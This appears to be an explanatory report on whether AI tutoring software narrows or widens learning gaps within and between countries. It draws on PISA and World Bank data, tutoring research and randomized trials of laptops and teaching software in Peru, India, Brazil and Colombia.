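# AI Tutoring and Global Skill Gaps: Who Gains, and What That Means for the Pace of AI

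## What the learning gaps are and how gains are measured

An AI tutor is a program that teaches by conversation, asking a pupil questions, giving hints and explaining. It is built on a large language model, the type of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most families have never been able to afford private tutoring. The people who build and fund AI tutors expect cheap software to bring it to everyone, with the largest gains going to children whose schools teach them least. Sceptics expect children who are already ahead to gain most, because a pupil needs a device, an internet connection, enough reading ability to follow a written exchange and some reason to keep going, and the children who have all of these are mostly ahead already. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is about what AI means for the 5.6 billion people who live in low- and middle-income countries.

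Much of the disagreement arises because people use "learning gap" to mean different things. They may mean the gap between countries, between richer and poorer pupils in one country, or between stronger and weaker pupils in one class. One of these gaps can narrow while another stays the same or widens.

### Three gaps

The gap between countries appears first in basic reading. The World Bank and the UNESCO Institute for Statistics use "learning poverty" to mean the inability to read and understand a simple text by age 10. The World Bank's *Learning Poverty Measure* (2021) explains that the rate is the share of primary-age children who are out of school, all of whom the Bank assumes cannot read, plus the share who are enrolled but score below a minimum level on reading tests. If 10% of children are out of school and 60% of pupils score below the minimum, the rate is 10% plus 60% of the remaining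 90%, or 64%.

The World Bank and its partners estimated in June 2022 that 70% of 10-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries were in learning poverty, up from 57% before the pandemic (*Report finds 70% of 10-year-olds in 'learning poverty'*, 2022). The World Bank still gives the 70% figure on its page about foundational learning, though it comes from simulations of how school closures affected reading, not from new tests. In Sub-Saharan Africa the rate had reached 86% even before the pandemic, according to NL4WorldBank, a site that carries World Bank texts. Because the rate is a headcount, a programme that takes a child from not knowing the alphabet to reading short sentences may do a great deal of good without changing it. The Bank therefore also calculates how far below the minimum reading level the average struggling reader falls.

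For older pupils the best comparison is PISA, a test of 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives average science scores of 597 for Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, four parts of China that PISA reports as one system, 482 for the average OECD country, and 317 for Rwanda. The spread is 280 points in science, 301 in mathematics and 234 in reading. In 11 school systems, more than three-quarters of pupils scored below the level that the OECD treats as the minimum for using science in ordinary life. In the poorer systems of Cambodia, Indonesia and Kosovo, even a pupil who outscores 90% of pupils nationally is below the OECD average.

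The true gap is probably larger than 280 points, because PISA leaves out 15-year-olds who have dropped out or are still in primary grades. In Rwanda, the sample represents only 32% of the age group.

Within countries, the OECD compares the most advantaged quarter of pupils with the least advantaged quarter, using an index of parents' education, occupation and household possessions. Across OECD countries, the advantaged quarter scored 85 points higher in science, 83 in mathematics and 77 in reading. About 37% of disadvantaged pupils fell below the minimum level in science, compared with 12% of advantaged pupils.

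The distance between strong and weak pupils, whatever their background, is much wider. In science 259 points now separate the pupil at the 90th percentile from the pupil at the 10th, on average across the 35 OECD countries with comparable data, and the OECD has never measured a larger gap. It grew by more than 15 points between 2018 and 2025, because the weakest pupils fell while the strongest held steady. Andreas Schleicher, in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, puts the share of 15-year-olds in OECD countries who are low performers in all three subjects at 29%, up from 25% in 2022. (The OECD's press release says one in five, because it leaves out teenagers whom the test did not cover.)

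In PISA, on average 69% of the variation in science scores lies between pupils of the same school. This is close to a comparison within classes, though some of those pupils are in different grades or ability groups. But in Kenya, Rwanda and Zambia, as in Germany and the Netherlands, at least half of the variation lies between schools, so which schools get tutoring software could matter as much as who uses it within them.

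### What counts as narrowing

In OECD countries, the gap by family background shrank between 2022 and 2025, while the gap between strong and weak pupils grew. Both can happen because family background accounts for only about 12% of the variation in science scores, and many weak pupils come from well-off homes.

The shrinking is also less cheerful than it sounds. The family gap in science closed by 13 points, mostly because advantaged pupils lost 8; the 5-point rise among disadvantaged pupils is too small to distinguish from no change. In reading both groups got worse, the advantaged by 20 points and the disadvantaged by 4, and the gap duly narrowed. Individual systems show how many different histories can lie behind a change in the same number:

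| Change in science score, 2022 to 2025 | Disadvantaged pupils | Advantaged pupils | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | +5 | −8 | −13 |
| Georgia | +55 | +29 | −27 |
| Israel | +7 | −30 | −37 |
| Philippines | +10 | +36 | +26 |
| Hong Kong | −27 | −10 | +17 |

(The OECD rounds each figure separately, so the columns do not always subtract exactly.)

Hardly anyone would choose Israel's result over Georgia's, where both groups rose and the poorer one rose faster, even though Israel did best in the last column. The Philippines is the hard case, and it matters most for AI tutors. Poorer pupils there scored somewhat higher than before but fell further behind. Someone who cares mainly about whether children can read and count should welcome a tutor with that effect, but someone who sees schooling as a competition for university places and good jobs has reason to object, since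 poorer children are now in a worse position to compete.

The gap between countries has also been closing because scores fell further in OECD countries than elsewhere, not because poorer countries on the whole learned more. According to the OECD, reading scores fell by 28 points in its member countries and by 16 points among the other participants between 2015 and 2025, while mathematics scores fell by 22 and 8 points. The World Bank (2026) found that two-thirds of low- and middle-income countries had gone backwards over the past 15 years in at least one of nutrition, learning or workforce skills.

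Average scores can mislead in the other direction too. When a country keeps more teenagers in school, pupils who would once have dropped out enter the sample and pull the average down. In Guatemala and Morocco, average scores fell as more 15-year-olds entered the sample, but the score reached by the top quarter of the whole age group did not change in at least two of the three subjects. A tutoring programme that kept struggling pupils in school could therefore lower its country's average PISA score.

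### How researchers measure a gain

Test scores change for many reasons, so a rise after a school adopts an AI tutor is weak evidence that the tutor helped. The school may also have hired a new head teacher. In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lottery which pupils, classes or schools get the programme. With enough of them, the two groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference in scores to the programme.

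Researchers usually report that difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile, the middle of the group, to about the 60th. Using SD lets researchers compare results from different tests, but they have to assume that an SD represents an equal gain on each test. The Blavatnik School of Government's *How to Improve Education* (2023) points out that such comparisons treat the gap between the median pupil and the 66th-percentile pupil in a fourth-grade mathematics class in Kenya as equal to the gap between pupils at those percentiles in a twelfth-grade history class in Peru.

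The spread of scores also differs between countries. In science, the SD is 63 points in Cambodia and more than 105 in Zambia, so a gain of 0.25 SD is worth about 16 PISA points in Cambodia and at least 26 in Zambia. PISA's designers originally set one SD at 100 points across OECD pupils, which makes a gain of 0.25 SD worth 25 points on that scale. A 25-point gain would close roughly 30% of the 85-point family gap if only the disadvantaged quarter received it, and about 9% of the gap between Rwanda and the top of the table.

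Trials also differ in whose gain they report. Suppose a school system offers an AI tutor to 1,000 pupils, 400 of them use it, and the average gain across all 1,000 is 0.10 SD. That average is the intent-to-treat effect. The average gain among the 400 users is the treatment-on-the-treated effect. If the offer did nothing for the other 600, this effect is 0.10 divided by 0.4, or 0.25 SD. That assumption can fail, for instance if the 600 benefit from a teacher who now has more time for them.

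Enthusiasts tend to quote the effect on pupils who use a tutor, which is larger than the average effect on all pupils offered one (the intent-to-treat effect). Some published figures estimate the gain for a given amount of use. A World Bank blog post, for example, cites a gain of 0.6 SD in mathematics for 90 days of participation in a technology-aided teaching programme in India. That figure is useful to a parent who knows the child will attend, but a minister who wants to know how a country's gaps will change needs the intent-to-treat effect, measured separately for pupils who began ahead and pupils who began behind. If a tutor adds 0.25 SD for anyone who uses it, and 60% of richer pupils and 20% of poorer pupils use it, the richer group gains 0.15 SD on average and the poorer group 0.05 SD. The gap widens by 0.10 SD even though the tutor teaches every user equally well.

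### From standard deviations to years of learning

Few people outside education research have a feel for 0.25 SD, so reports often convert it into years of schooling. *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019) is the usual source for poorer countries. Ideally, Evans and Yuan would have followed children through school with one test that spans all grades, but no such test exists across countries. They instead used reading tests the World Bank had given to people aged 15 to 64 in the cities of Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam.

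The simpler method compares the average score of adults who completed one year of school with that of adults who completed two, then two with three, and so on up to twelve. The average difference is 0.15 SD per year, so one SD takes about 6.8 years of school. The other method is a regression that adjusts for age and sex. Its highest estimate is 0.21 SD per year, or 4.7 years per SD. By these two estimates, a gain of 0.25 SD equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning.

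The number is large because pupils in these schools normally learn so little in a year. Evans and Yuan calculate that pupils in Finland and Texas gain about 0.3 SD a year, and at that pace the same 0.25 SD equals ten months of schooling. The conversion divides the programme's gain by the gain in a normal year, so the result grows without limit as the normal gain approaches zero.

The figure is uncertain for other reasons too. People who stay in school longer differ from those who leave, and some of that difference is counted as an effect of schooling. The result also depends on country and method. For Colombia alone, one SD equals 4.8 years by one method and 9.3 by the other. *The time trap* (Betebenner and DePascale, 2024) argues that reporting American state test results as years of learning is misguided. The OECD's chapter on the 2025 results warns against using one figure for every country,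 but its press release converts the 28-point fall in reading into about a year and a half. The usual rule is 20 PISA points to a year, but pupils in Serbia gain only about 14 points a year in science. Serbia's 18-point fall in science since 2022 is therefore 0.9 years by the usual rule and about 1.3 years at Serbia's own rate.

Still, the conversion helps readers avoid dismissing small effects out of hand. Evans and Yuan put the median effect of programmes that give teachers detailed lesson plans and training at 0.13 SD, which in these five countries is equivalent to 0.6 to 0.9 of an ordinary school year's learning.

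### Where the hope comes from

Hopes for AI tutors go back to a 1984 paper on human tutoring, *The 2 Sigma Problem*, in which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a private tutor finished about two standard deviations above pupils in an ordinary class of thirty. The average tutored pupil did better than 98% of the ordinary class. Bloom thought tutoring was too expensive for most societies to provide on a large scale, and he challenged researchers to find a cheaper way to get the same result. Developers of teaching software have quoted that challenge ever since.

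The evidence for Bloom's two-SD tutoring effect was thin. It came mainly from experiments by two of his doctoral students, who taught short units on unfamiliar topics, probability and map-making, for about three weeks and then tested pupils on those units. Tutored pupils also took regular quizzes and had their mistakes corrected before they moved on, which the ordinary classes did not. When a class of thirty got the quizzes and corrections without the tutors, it gained about one SD, so perhaps half of the effect had little to do with having a tutor. If two SD on these tests meant the same as two SD on a broad reading test, three weeks of tutoring would equal more than six years of school even at the pace pupils learn in Finland, which is implausible.

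André Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan (2020), in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring*, pooled 96 randomized trials of human tutoring and found an average gain of 0.37 SD, enough to lift a middle-ranked pupil to about the 64th percentile. That is less than a fifth of Bloom's figure but still a very good result by the standards of education research.

Even 0.37 SD is probably too high for a programme that serves a whole school system. Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, gathered 265 trials and then looked only at large programmes judged by standardized tests, the kind American school districts would run. The effects were a third to a half as large as in the full set, mainly because gains shrank steeply as programmes grew. The reduction was smaller for programmes that kept to a package of recommended design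 features. The same discount would reduce 0.37 SD to between 0.12 and 0.19. This estimate is rough because it applies a ratio from one set of trials to another, but it is a fairer guide than Bloom's two SD to what human tutors achieve in large programmes, and so to what an AI tutor has to match.

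## Why a cheap tutor could narrow gaps or widen them

An AI tutor could work as well as the best large human tutoring programmes and still leave poorer children further behind, because its effect on the gap depends on which children use it and what they would otherwise be doing. The Gates Foundation, which backs AI tutoring, promoted its *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* with the line that AI "could be a great equalizer—or widen the gap". Lake (2026) reports in *The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools* that teachers have warned this spending could widen the gap.

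### The case for narrowing

Sal Khan, founder of the teaching website Khan Academy, told a TED audience in 2023 that AI would soon be able to tutor every student in the world. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI listed personalized education among the technology's main benefits. Education International's *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (2026) treats the panel's view as a repeat of Khan's promise.

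Cheap AI tutors could help badly taught children most, because those children learn less in the time a tutor would replace. A pupil in a well-staffed school who also has a private teacher on Saturdays already gets explanations and corrections from people who know her, so an hour with software replaces something nearly as good, or better. For a pupil in a class of sixty with one teacher, the same hour may replace copying from a blackboard. If the software teaches both pupils the same amount, the pupil in the crowded class gains more.

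Mixed-ability classes add to this. A teacher can pitch a lesson at only one level, and many pupils in any lesson are far from that level, since most of the variation in PISA science scores is between pupils at the same school. A tutor that starts from what each pupil can already do should help most in classes where the most pupils can't follow the lesson. A program that covers primary arithmetic also has little to offer a child who has mastered it.

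Private lessons widen the gap because only some families can afford them. A human tutor can teach only one pupil or a few at a time, but a software provider can serve one more user for the cost of a little computing. A government that could never hire a tutor for each child might therefore be able to pay for a program that serves them all. Better-off families would then lose part of an advantage they now pay for.

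So far the strongest evidence that AI helps weaker performers most comes from workplaces rather than schools. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) collects several of these results. When customer-support agents got an assistant trained on the conversations of their most successful colleagues, novices improved most. Inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. In both jobs the AI supplied know-how that the weaker workers lacked. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which AI also narrowed the gap between people with more and less formal education, provided that everyone had equal access and some basic instruction.

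These studies are weak evidence about schooling because they measured how well people worked with AI, while schools need to know what pupils can do without it. If a program writes a weak pupil's essay, the gap in essay quality narrows, but the gap in writing skill stays the same or widens. In *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education*, Walsh (2026) reports that Gates is more worried than he was a few years ago that AI could lead to people learning less.

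### The case for widening

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the pessimistic theory, which they called the knowledge gap hypothesis, in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. It holds that as the media bring more information into a society, people of higher status absorb it faster, so the gap in knowledge grows. Poorer people still learn under this hypothesis, but more slowly.

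The evidence from Tichenor and colleagues was only suggestive. In American polls, the share of college-educated people who expected humans to reach the moon rose from under 20% in 1949 to over 80% in 1965, while among people with only a grade-school education it never exceeded 38%. The researchers also compared a community whose newspapers were on strike with a nearby one that had its daily paper. On an 11-question test of current affairs, college-educated people outscored high-school-educated people by 1.08 questions in the community with a paper and by only 0.44 in the one without. The communities also differed in other ways, and the researchers called that result tentative.

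They gave five reasons for the gap, and all five apply to a child with a chatbot. Educated people read better, and a child who struggles to read cannot follow a written hint. Educated people also know more to begin with, and an explanation of long division does not help a child who cannot subtract. They know more people who discuss such things, much as some children have a parent nearby who can help when the program confuses them. They seek out information, as keen pupils open a learning program without being told. Finally, the medium, print, suited their tastes.

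However, a tutor could be designed to weaken some of these reasons. One that speaks and listens is easier for a weak reader to use, and Tichenor and colleagues suspected that television might be a "knowledge leveler" in some areas because its use depended less on education. They also thought gaps might close if publicity lasted until slower learners caught up. Newspapers usually moved on before then, but a tutor can keep explaining fractions for as long as a pupil needs.

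In *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing* (2005), Ceci and Papierno applied the argument to programmes for children. They argued that many such programmes help disadvantaged children but widen the gap once everyone can have them, because advantaged children gain even more. One likely reason is that new learning builds on old, so pupils who already know more can learn more from the same lesson. If researchers test a programme only on struggling pupils, it will look like a way to close gaps, but it may widen them when a ministry offers it to the whole country. Khan's promise of a tutor for all of the world's students is close to a universal offer. Ceci and Papierno did not assume that wider gaps must be bad, since a country may also want to raise its top students, and they treated that as a political and moral choice.

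Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who studies technology in poor countries, argued more generally in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011) that technology multiplies what people and institutions already can and want to do, and cannot replace ability or will that they lack. Suppose two pupils' skills stand at 100 and 50. A technology that adds 10 to each leaves them 50 apart, while one that multiplies each by 1.2 takes them to 120 and 60, widening the gap to 60.

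Toyama traced the effect to differences in access, capacity and motivation. To isolate capacity, he imagined giving an academic and a poor farmer the same internet-connected computer and a day to raise money for charity. The academic would raise far more, and since the machines are identical, the difference must lie in education, contacts and confidence. His main real-world example was the telecentre, a room with computers and internet access that governments or charities set up in a poor village. Backers expected distance education and better health care, but most of the use came from young men playing games and watching films, and many centres closed within months or years. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted organisation or a capable entrepreneur behind them. He also cited Mark Warschauer's research, which found that computers could improve well-run schools but did nothing,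 or some harm, in schools that struggled with the basics.

Toyama admitted that the research on telecentres was limited in rigour, and an AI tutor challenges his theory more than a room of computers does. A village computer is useful to someone who knows what to do with it. A tutor can explain, ask questions and correct mistakes, and these abilities are part of the capacity that he thought technology could not replace.

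### The record of free online courses

The closest precedent is the massive open online course (MOOC), a university course that anyone could join over the internet, usually for free. Like AI tutors, MOOCs cost little to extend to one more learner, and their promoters said they would "democratize education". To check this, Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education?*, matched 164,198 American participants in 68 courses that Harvard and MIT ran between 2012 and 2014 to data on their neighbourhoods. The typical household income in participants' neighbourhoods was about $12,000 above the national average, and about $23,000 above it for participants aged 13 to 17. An extra $20,000 of neighbourhood income raised the odds of taking part by 27%.

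The divide continued inside the courses. Among similar teenagers in the same course, those with a parent who held a bachelor's degree had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate as those whose parents did not.

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) found the same pattern between countries in the records of 5.63 million learners. In 2017–18, countries that the UN rates very high on human development supplied 56% of enrolments and 69% of certificates. Countries rated low supplied 3.2% of enrolments and 1.4% of certificates, or 298 certificates from almost 55,000 enrolments. These countries' share of enrolments had risen since 2013–14, but their share of certificates had fallen. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente named artificial intelligence as a likely next case for the same caution.

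René Kizilcec and colleagues tried five kinds of prompt on 269,169 students in 247 online courses, according to the review *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education*. Reminders and encouragement that had worked in small trials had minimal effect at that scale. Only one kind of prompt, which linked the course to what students cared about, modestly helped disadvantaged students, and only in courses that already had a gap between them and other students.

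This evidence doesn't settle whether AI tutors would narrow or widen gaps. The MOOC studies are observational and cover volunteers taking university-level courses. A tutor that answers questions and drops back to easier work may lose fewer weak learners than recorded lectures did. Hansen and Reich also give a counterexample, the television programme *Sesame Street*. Early research found that advantaged children watched it more and learned at least as much from it, but later research found that it narrowed a gap in school readiness. A plausible reason is that it taught letters and numbers, which better-off children would have learned anyway, and that children only had to watch.

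### Who gets more from an hour

Even pupils who put in the same hours may not learn the same amount. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a randomized experiment with 318 university students, found that students from higher-ranked universities, or with more prior knowledge, used an AI assistant more actively and critically and tended to gain more. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found a new gap between students who were good at getting useful answers from the AI and those who were not, but the gap between students with high and low grades did not widen. Both studies involved adults who had already reached university, and ten-year-olds may well differ.

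Dang and Nguyen offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They use "judgement burden" for the expertise a learner needs to sort good AI output from bad before learning from it. When users must do this sorting themselves, those who already know the subject should benefit most. The clearest example comes from Kenya, where entrepreneurs received an AI business adviser. Strong performers did better and weak performers did worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed.

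In one half of a first-year economics course in Britain, Dang and Nguyen had a teaching assistant check AI-made podcasts, question sheets and study guides before students saw them. Marks were 2.34 points out of 50 higher than predicted from the other half of the course and the previous year's students, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of students. The study had only 170 students and no random assignment, and the average gain weakened when Dang and Nguyen dropped the lowest marks from the earlier year. They also acknowledge that extra material of any kind might have helped weak students most. This kind of checking is harder to apply to AI tutors because nobody can check in advance the replies that a tutor generates during a conversation, though a developer can base the tutor on lessons that teachers have checked.

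### Four factors

Much of the disagreement comes down to a multiplication:

average gain of a group = access × uptake × hours × gain per hour

Access is the share of the group with a working device and connection. Uptake is the share of those pupils who use the tutor, hours is the average time each user spends on it, and gain per hour is the increase in test scores per hour of use, in standard deviations. Because these factors multiply, a group that is somewhat behind on several ends up with a much smaller average gain.

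Suppose a tutor adds 0.015 SD per hour for every user in two groups, a better-off A and a poorer B.

| Arrangement | Access | Uptake | Hours | Average gain | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, optional use | 0.95 | 0.4 | 30 | 0.17 SD | |
| B, optional use | 0.35 | 0.4 | 15 | 0.03 SD | widens by 0.14 SD |
| B, with as much access as A | 0.95 | 0.4 | 15 | 0.09 SD | widens by 0.09 SD |
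| B, with the tutor in the school timetable | 1.0 | 0.7 | 30 | 0.32 SD | narrows by 0.14 SD |

The last two rows compare B with A's optional use. The rate of 0.015 SD per hour is generous, since a pupil with 30 hours would gain 0.45 SD, more than the 0.37 SD average in trials of human tutoring. A lower rate would shrink every gain in the table by the same proportion without changing its direction.

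With optional use, B can catch up only if its pupils learn more than five times as much per hour as A's (0.17 SD over an average of 2.1 hours per child is about 0.08 SD an hour). That is a lot to expect, even if the argument about scarce teachers is right. Devices alone close a little over a third of the difference. Timetabling reverses it, because scheduled lessons don't depend on a child wanting to study or a parent insisting. In *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning*, Asanov, Asanov and colleagues (2023) make a related point from experiments with over 45,000 high school students in Ecuador. Unlike volunteers in MOOCs, school pupils take part in online learning partly because of what their teachers and schools do.

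The reversal also depends on A's schools not scheduling time for the tutor. If they schedule it as well, and both groups keep using it at home, each group gains another 0.32 SD and the gap widens by 0.14 SD, which is the pattern Ceci and Papierno describe.

The gain per hour of tutoring should also subtract what the student would have gained from the activity it replaced, so it can be negative. Korchevskyi (2026), in *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher*, expects every child to have a tutor soon, "just maybe not a human one". If poor school systems used the software to spend less on teachers while rich ones added it to good teaching, the gap could grow even with equal access.

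### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What researchers should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling | For equal hours, the largest gains among weak pupils and in badly staffed schools | Pupils who began ahead gain more from the same hours |
| Knowledge gap (Tichenor and colleagues) | Educated families gain first; the gap shrinks if the tutor speaks and the programme lasts | Weak readers gain as much as strong ones from a short, text-based programme |
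| Universal programmes (Ceci and Papierno) | Everyone gains, but an offer open to all widens the gap | An offer open to all helps weak pupils most |
| Amplification (Toyama) | Little or no gain where teaching is weak and no capable adult runs the sessions | Solid gains in weak schools with little adult help |
| Online-course pattern (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente) | Use and completion rise with income even when the tutor is free | Rich and poor pupils use a free, optional tutor equally |
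| Judgement burden (Dang and Nguyen) | Open-ended chat favours strong pupils; checked material favours weak ones | Weak pupils gain most from unrestricted chat |

When researchers supply the devices and supervise the sessions, they control access and uptake, so their trial can show whether weak pupils learn more per hour but not whether poor pupils would have used the tutor unprompted. Surveys and usage records can show who uses a tutor, but usually not how much they learned. Gaps could therefore widen after a national launch even if the supervised trial went well, if pupils get the software without the supervision.

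## Trials of laptops and teaching software that gave little

Peru provides much more rigorous evidence on Toyama's theory than the village telecentres do. Its government gave laptops to children in the poorest rural districts and used a lottery to decide which schools got them first.

### One Laptop per Child in Peru

A team at the MIT Media Lab started One Laptop per Child in 2005 and designed a cheap, sturdy computer called the XO for children in poor countries. Its promoters advertised a price of $100, but governments paid about $200, more than two-fifths of what Peru spent on a primary pupil in 2009. About 40 countries took part, and Peru bought the most laptops, 902,000.

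Each XO came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a word processor, puzzles, music and programming tools, and parts of Wikipedia. None took a pupil through the maths or reading curriculum. Few schools had internet access, so most pupils had only what was on the machine. The government expected teachers to attend a 40-hour course on using the laptops and teaching with them.

The lottery covered 956 small rural schools, and two trials each studied a different set of them. Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 of the schools after 15 months. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used computers far more, both at school and at home. Their maths and language scores were no better than those of pupils in the comparison schools. The 2012 version of the paper also found no effect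 on enrolment, but it found some gain in general cognitive skills.

Fifteen months may be too short to see a benefit, because teachers might need years to work out how to use laptops in lessons, and children might benefit later in ways that early tests miss. The first trial could not test this, because the government gave laptops to the comparison schools once the study ended in 2011. In *Laptops in the Long-Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024) therefore used official records to follow 531 other schools from the same lottery, 296 with the programme and 235 without, until 2019.

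The first outcome was scores on the national exams that second-graders sat each year from 2009 to 2016. Scores in the laptop schools were slightly lower on average, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and there was no upward trend as teachers gained experience. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average gain above 0.05 SD in maths or 0.03 SD in reading. By comparison, Evans and Yuan's median effect for programmes that give teachers detailed lesson plans was 0.13 SD.

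Second-graders had used the laptops for two years at most, so Cueto and colleagues also followed pupils as they grew older. Eighth-graders who had attended laptop schools scored 0.03 SD higher in maths and 0.01 SD lower in reading, but neither figure differs reliably from zero. The only school-level change was in the share of pupils moving up a grade each year, which was one percentage point lower in the laptop schools than the 86.9% in the comparison schools. That difference barely passes a lenient statistical test after a correction for the number of outcomes, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025).

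The researchers grew more cautious over time about the effect on finishing school. In 2024 they reported that 2.2 percentage points fewer pupils completed primary school on time and 3.1 points fewer completed secondary school on time, but warned that neither result survived the same kind of correction. *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025) still listed these delays among its main findings. The final version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), reported no significant effect on completing either level, on performance in secondary school or on university enrolment. We can learn little from the university result, because only 6% of pupils from these schools go on to any tertiary education.

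A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools helps to explain the result. In laptop schools, 63% of teachers had received training on the XO, against 28% in comparison schools, yet the laptop-school teachers were no more skilled with it. They used computers in class only 0.8 hours a week more than the 3.7 hours reported in comparison schools. Pupils became better at using the XO, by 0.40 SD. Their gains on ordinary computers were smaller and less certain, and they did not improve on internet skills or on an overall index of reasoning, vocabulary and processing speed.

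Pupils in laptop schools were 14 percentage points more likely to use the laptops for entertainment, and children from poorer homes accounted for most of that increase. The delays in finishing primary school were also larger among children whose parents or guardians had less schooling. These are subgroup patterns, and the overall delay is itself uncertain, but both are in the direction that Toyama's theory and the knowledge gap hypothesis predict.

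The Peru trial may not settle whether computers help in poor schools, for two reasons. First, the comparison schools slowly acquired laptops too, reaching 0.4 per pupil by 2019, which would shrink any measured effect. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* that the findings also hold for the early years, when the difference in access was largest. Second, the laptops had no internet connection. Lakdawala and colleagues tracked Peruvian primary schools before and after they went online and found gains of 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year, growing to between 0.06 and 0.11 SD after five. Schools were not chosen for connection by lottery, so this evidence is weaker than the laptop trial's, but computers with internet access may help more than those without it.

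### When software takes the place of a lesson

The XO had almost no teaching program, so its failure is little evidence about software that does teach. Leigh Linden tested such software in the Indian state of Gujarat with Gyan Shala, a charity that ran schools for poor families. Its teachers were local women, many without the qualifications a government school would require, who followed a script divided into 15-minute blocks. The schools cost only about $40 per pupil a year and seem to have been good. On a 2003 test, their third-graders beat even fourth-graders from government schools in a nearby city in almost everything, though the two groups of children may have differed in other ways.

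The software gave pupils maths exercises that roughly matched the day's lesson. Two children shared each donated computer, one using the keyboard and the other the mouse, on a split screen. Pupils were meant to practise for an hour a day outside lessons, but in two rural districts the local administrators ran the sessions during the three-hour school day, so the computers replaced a third of the teaching.

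Linden (2008), in *Complement or Substitute?*, tested teaching software both during school and after hours. The in-school trial covered 23 schools, 11 of them with the software, for half of the 2004–05 school year. Pupils who used the software finished 0.57 SD behind those who didn't in maths, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil down to about the 28th percentile. Strong and weak pupils lost about equally. The after-hours trial covered 37 schools for the whole following year, and pupils gained 0.28 SD on average. Whether that average differs reliably from zero depends on the statistical method, but the weakest and the older pupils gained more, between 0.4 and 0.69 SD.

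Much the same program thus did serious harm when it replaced lessons and probably some good when pupils used it after hours. Linden's explanation was that pupils learned more from a Gyan Shala lesson than from an hour of computer drill. This is plausible, but the lottery decided only which schools got the software, not which version. The two versions ran in different places and years, one in villages and the other in a more urban area, and the after-hours pupils had twice as long with the software.

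A larger trial in Brazil tested a better program that replaced a smaller share of teaching. In *Are Public Schools in Developing Countries Ready to Integrate EdTech*, Ferman, Finamor and Lima (2019) worked with 157 public schools in five cities during 2017. Each week, teachers replaced one of their five or six maths lessons with 50 minutes in the computer lab on Khan Academy, which adjusts its exercises to how each pupil is doing. The Lemann Foundation, a Brazilian charity, trained the teachers for a day, visited the schools, supplied extra computers where they were scarce and helped with connection problems.

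A lottery decided which one grade in each school would get Khan Academy. The researchers then compared fifth- and ninth-graders whose grade got it with those in schools where another grade did. About 97% of the first group reported using the site, compared with 6% of the second. The two groups did equally well on the national exam, and the plausible range for the effect ran from a loss of 0.06 SD to a gain of 0.03 SD. Pupils' attitudes towards maths improved slightly, by 0.06 SD.

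Pupils spent few hours using the software. Between April and October, fifth-graders in the worst-equipped schools logged 540 minutes and ninth-graders in such schools logged 386. Only 37% of schools had a computer for every child; elsewhere pupils took turns and did other maths work for half the lesson. But low use does not fully explain the result. Nine hours at the generous rate of 0.015 SD an hour would add about 0.14 SD, and the trial could have detected an effect as small as 0.09 SD. Either pupils learned far more slowly than that, or they would have learned about as much in the lessons they missed.

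Ferman and colleagues found signs that fifth-graders gained where each child had a computer and lost where children shared. Among pupils with their own machines, girls and children from poorer homes seemed to gain most, the reverse of the pattern in Peru. This may be because a teacher supervised the class in Brazil, whereas Peruvian children could play on the laptops as they liked. The researchers regard the finding as only suggestive, because they had not planned in advance to compare pupils who had their own computers with those who shared, and schools with enough computers may have differed in other ways, such as in how motivated their head teachers were. They also think a national programme without the charity's help would do worse than theirs did.

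### Training the teachers as well

Training might get teachers to use computers they would otherwise ignore. Colombia tried this on a large scale with Computers for Education, a national programme that repairs computers donated by companies and installs them in public schools. *The Use and Misuse of Computers in Education* (Barrera-Osorio and Linden, 2009) reports a two-year randomized trial of the programme in 97 schools. Teachers got 20 months of support, much of it from a local university that focused on using computers to teach Spanish.

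The programme was delivered as planned. Schools that received it had an average of 13.4 computers, compared with 5.1 in the other schools, and 95% of their teachers reported being trained, compared with 8%. However, test scores in Spanish and maths differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations between the two groups, which was not statistically significant. The trial lost 37% of its pupils, mostly because their families moved away, but the children who left were similar in both groups.

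Teachers did not do what the programme had trained them to do. In schools with the programme, 42% of language teachers had used a computer in the previous week, up from 17%, but they did not use computers more often for class activities. Only 3 to 4% of pupils used computers in Spanish lessons, in schools with and without the programme. Almost all the extra use was in computer science lessons, where children learned to operate the machines.

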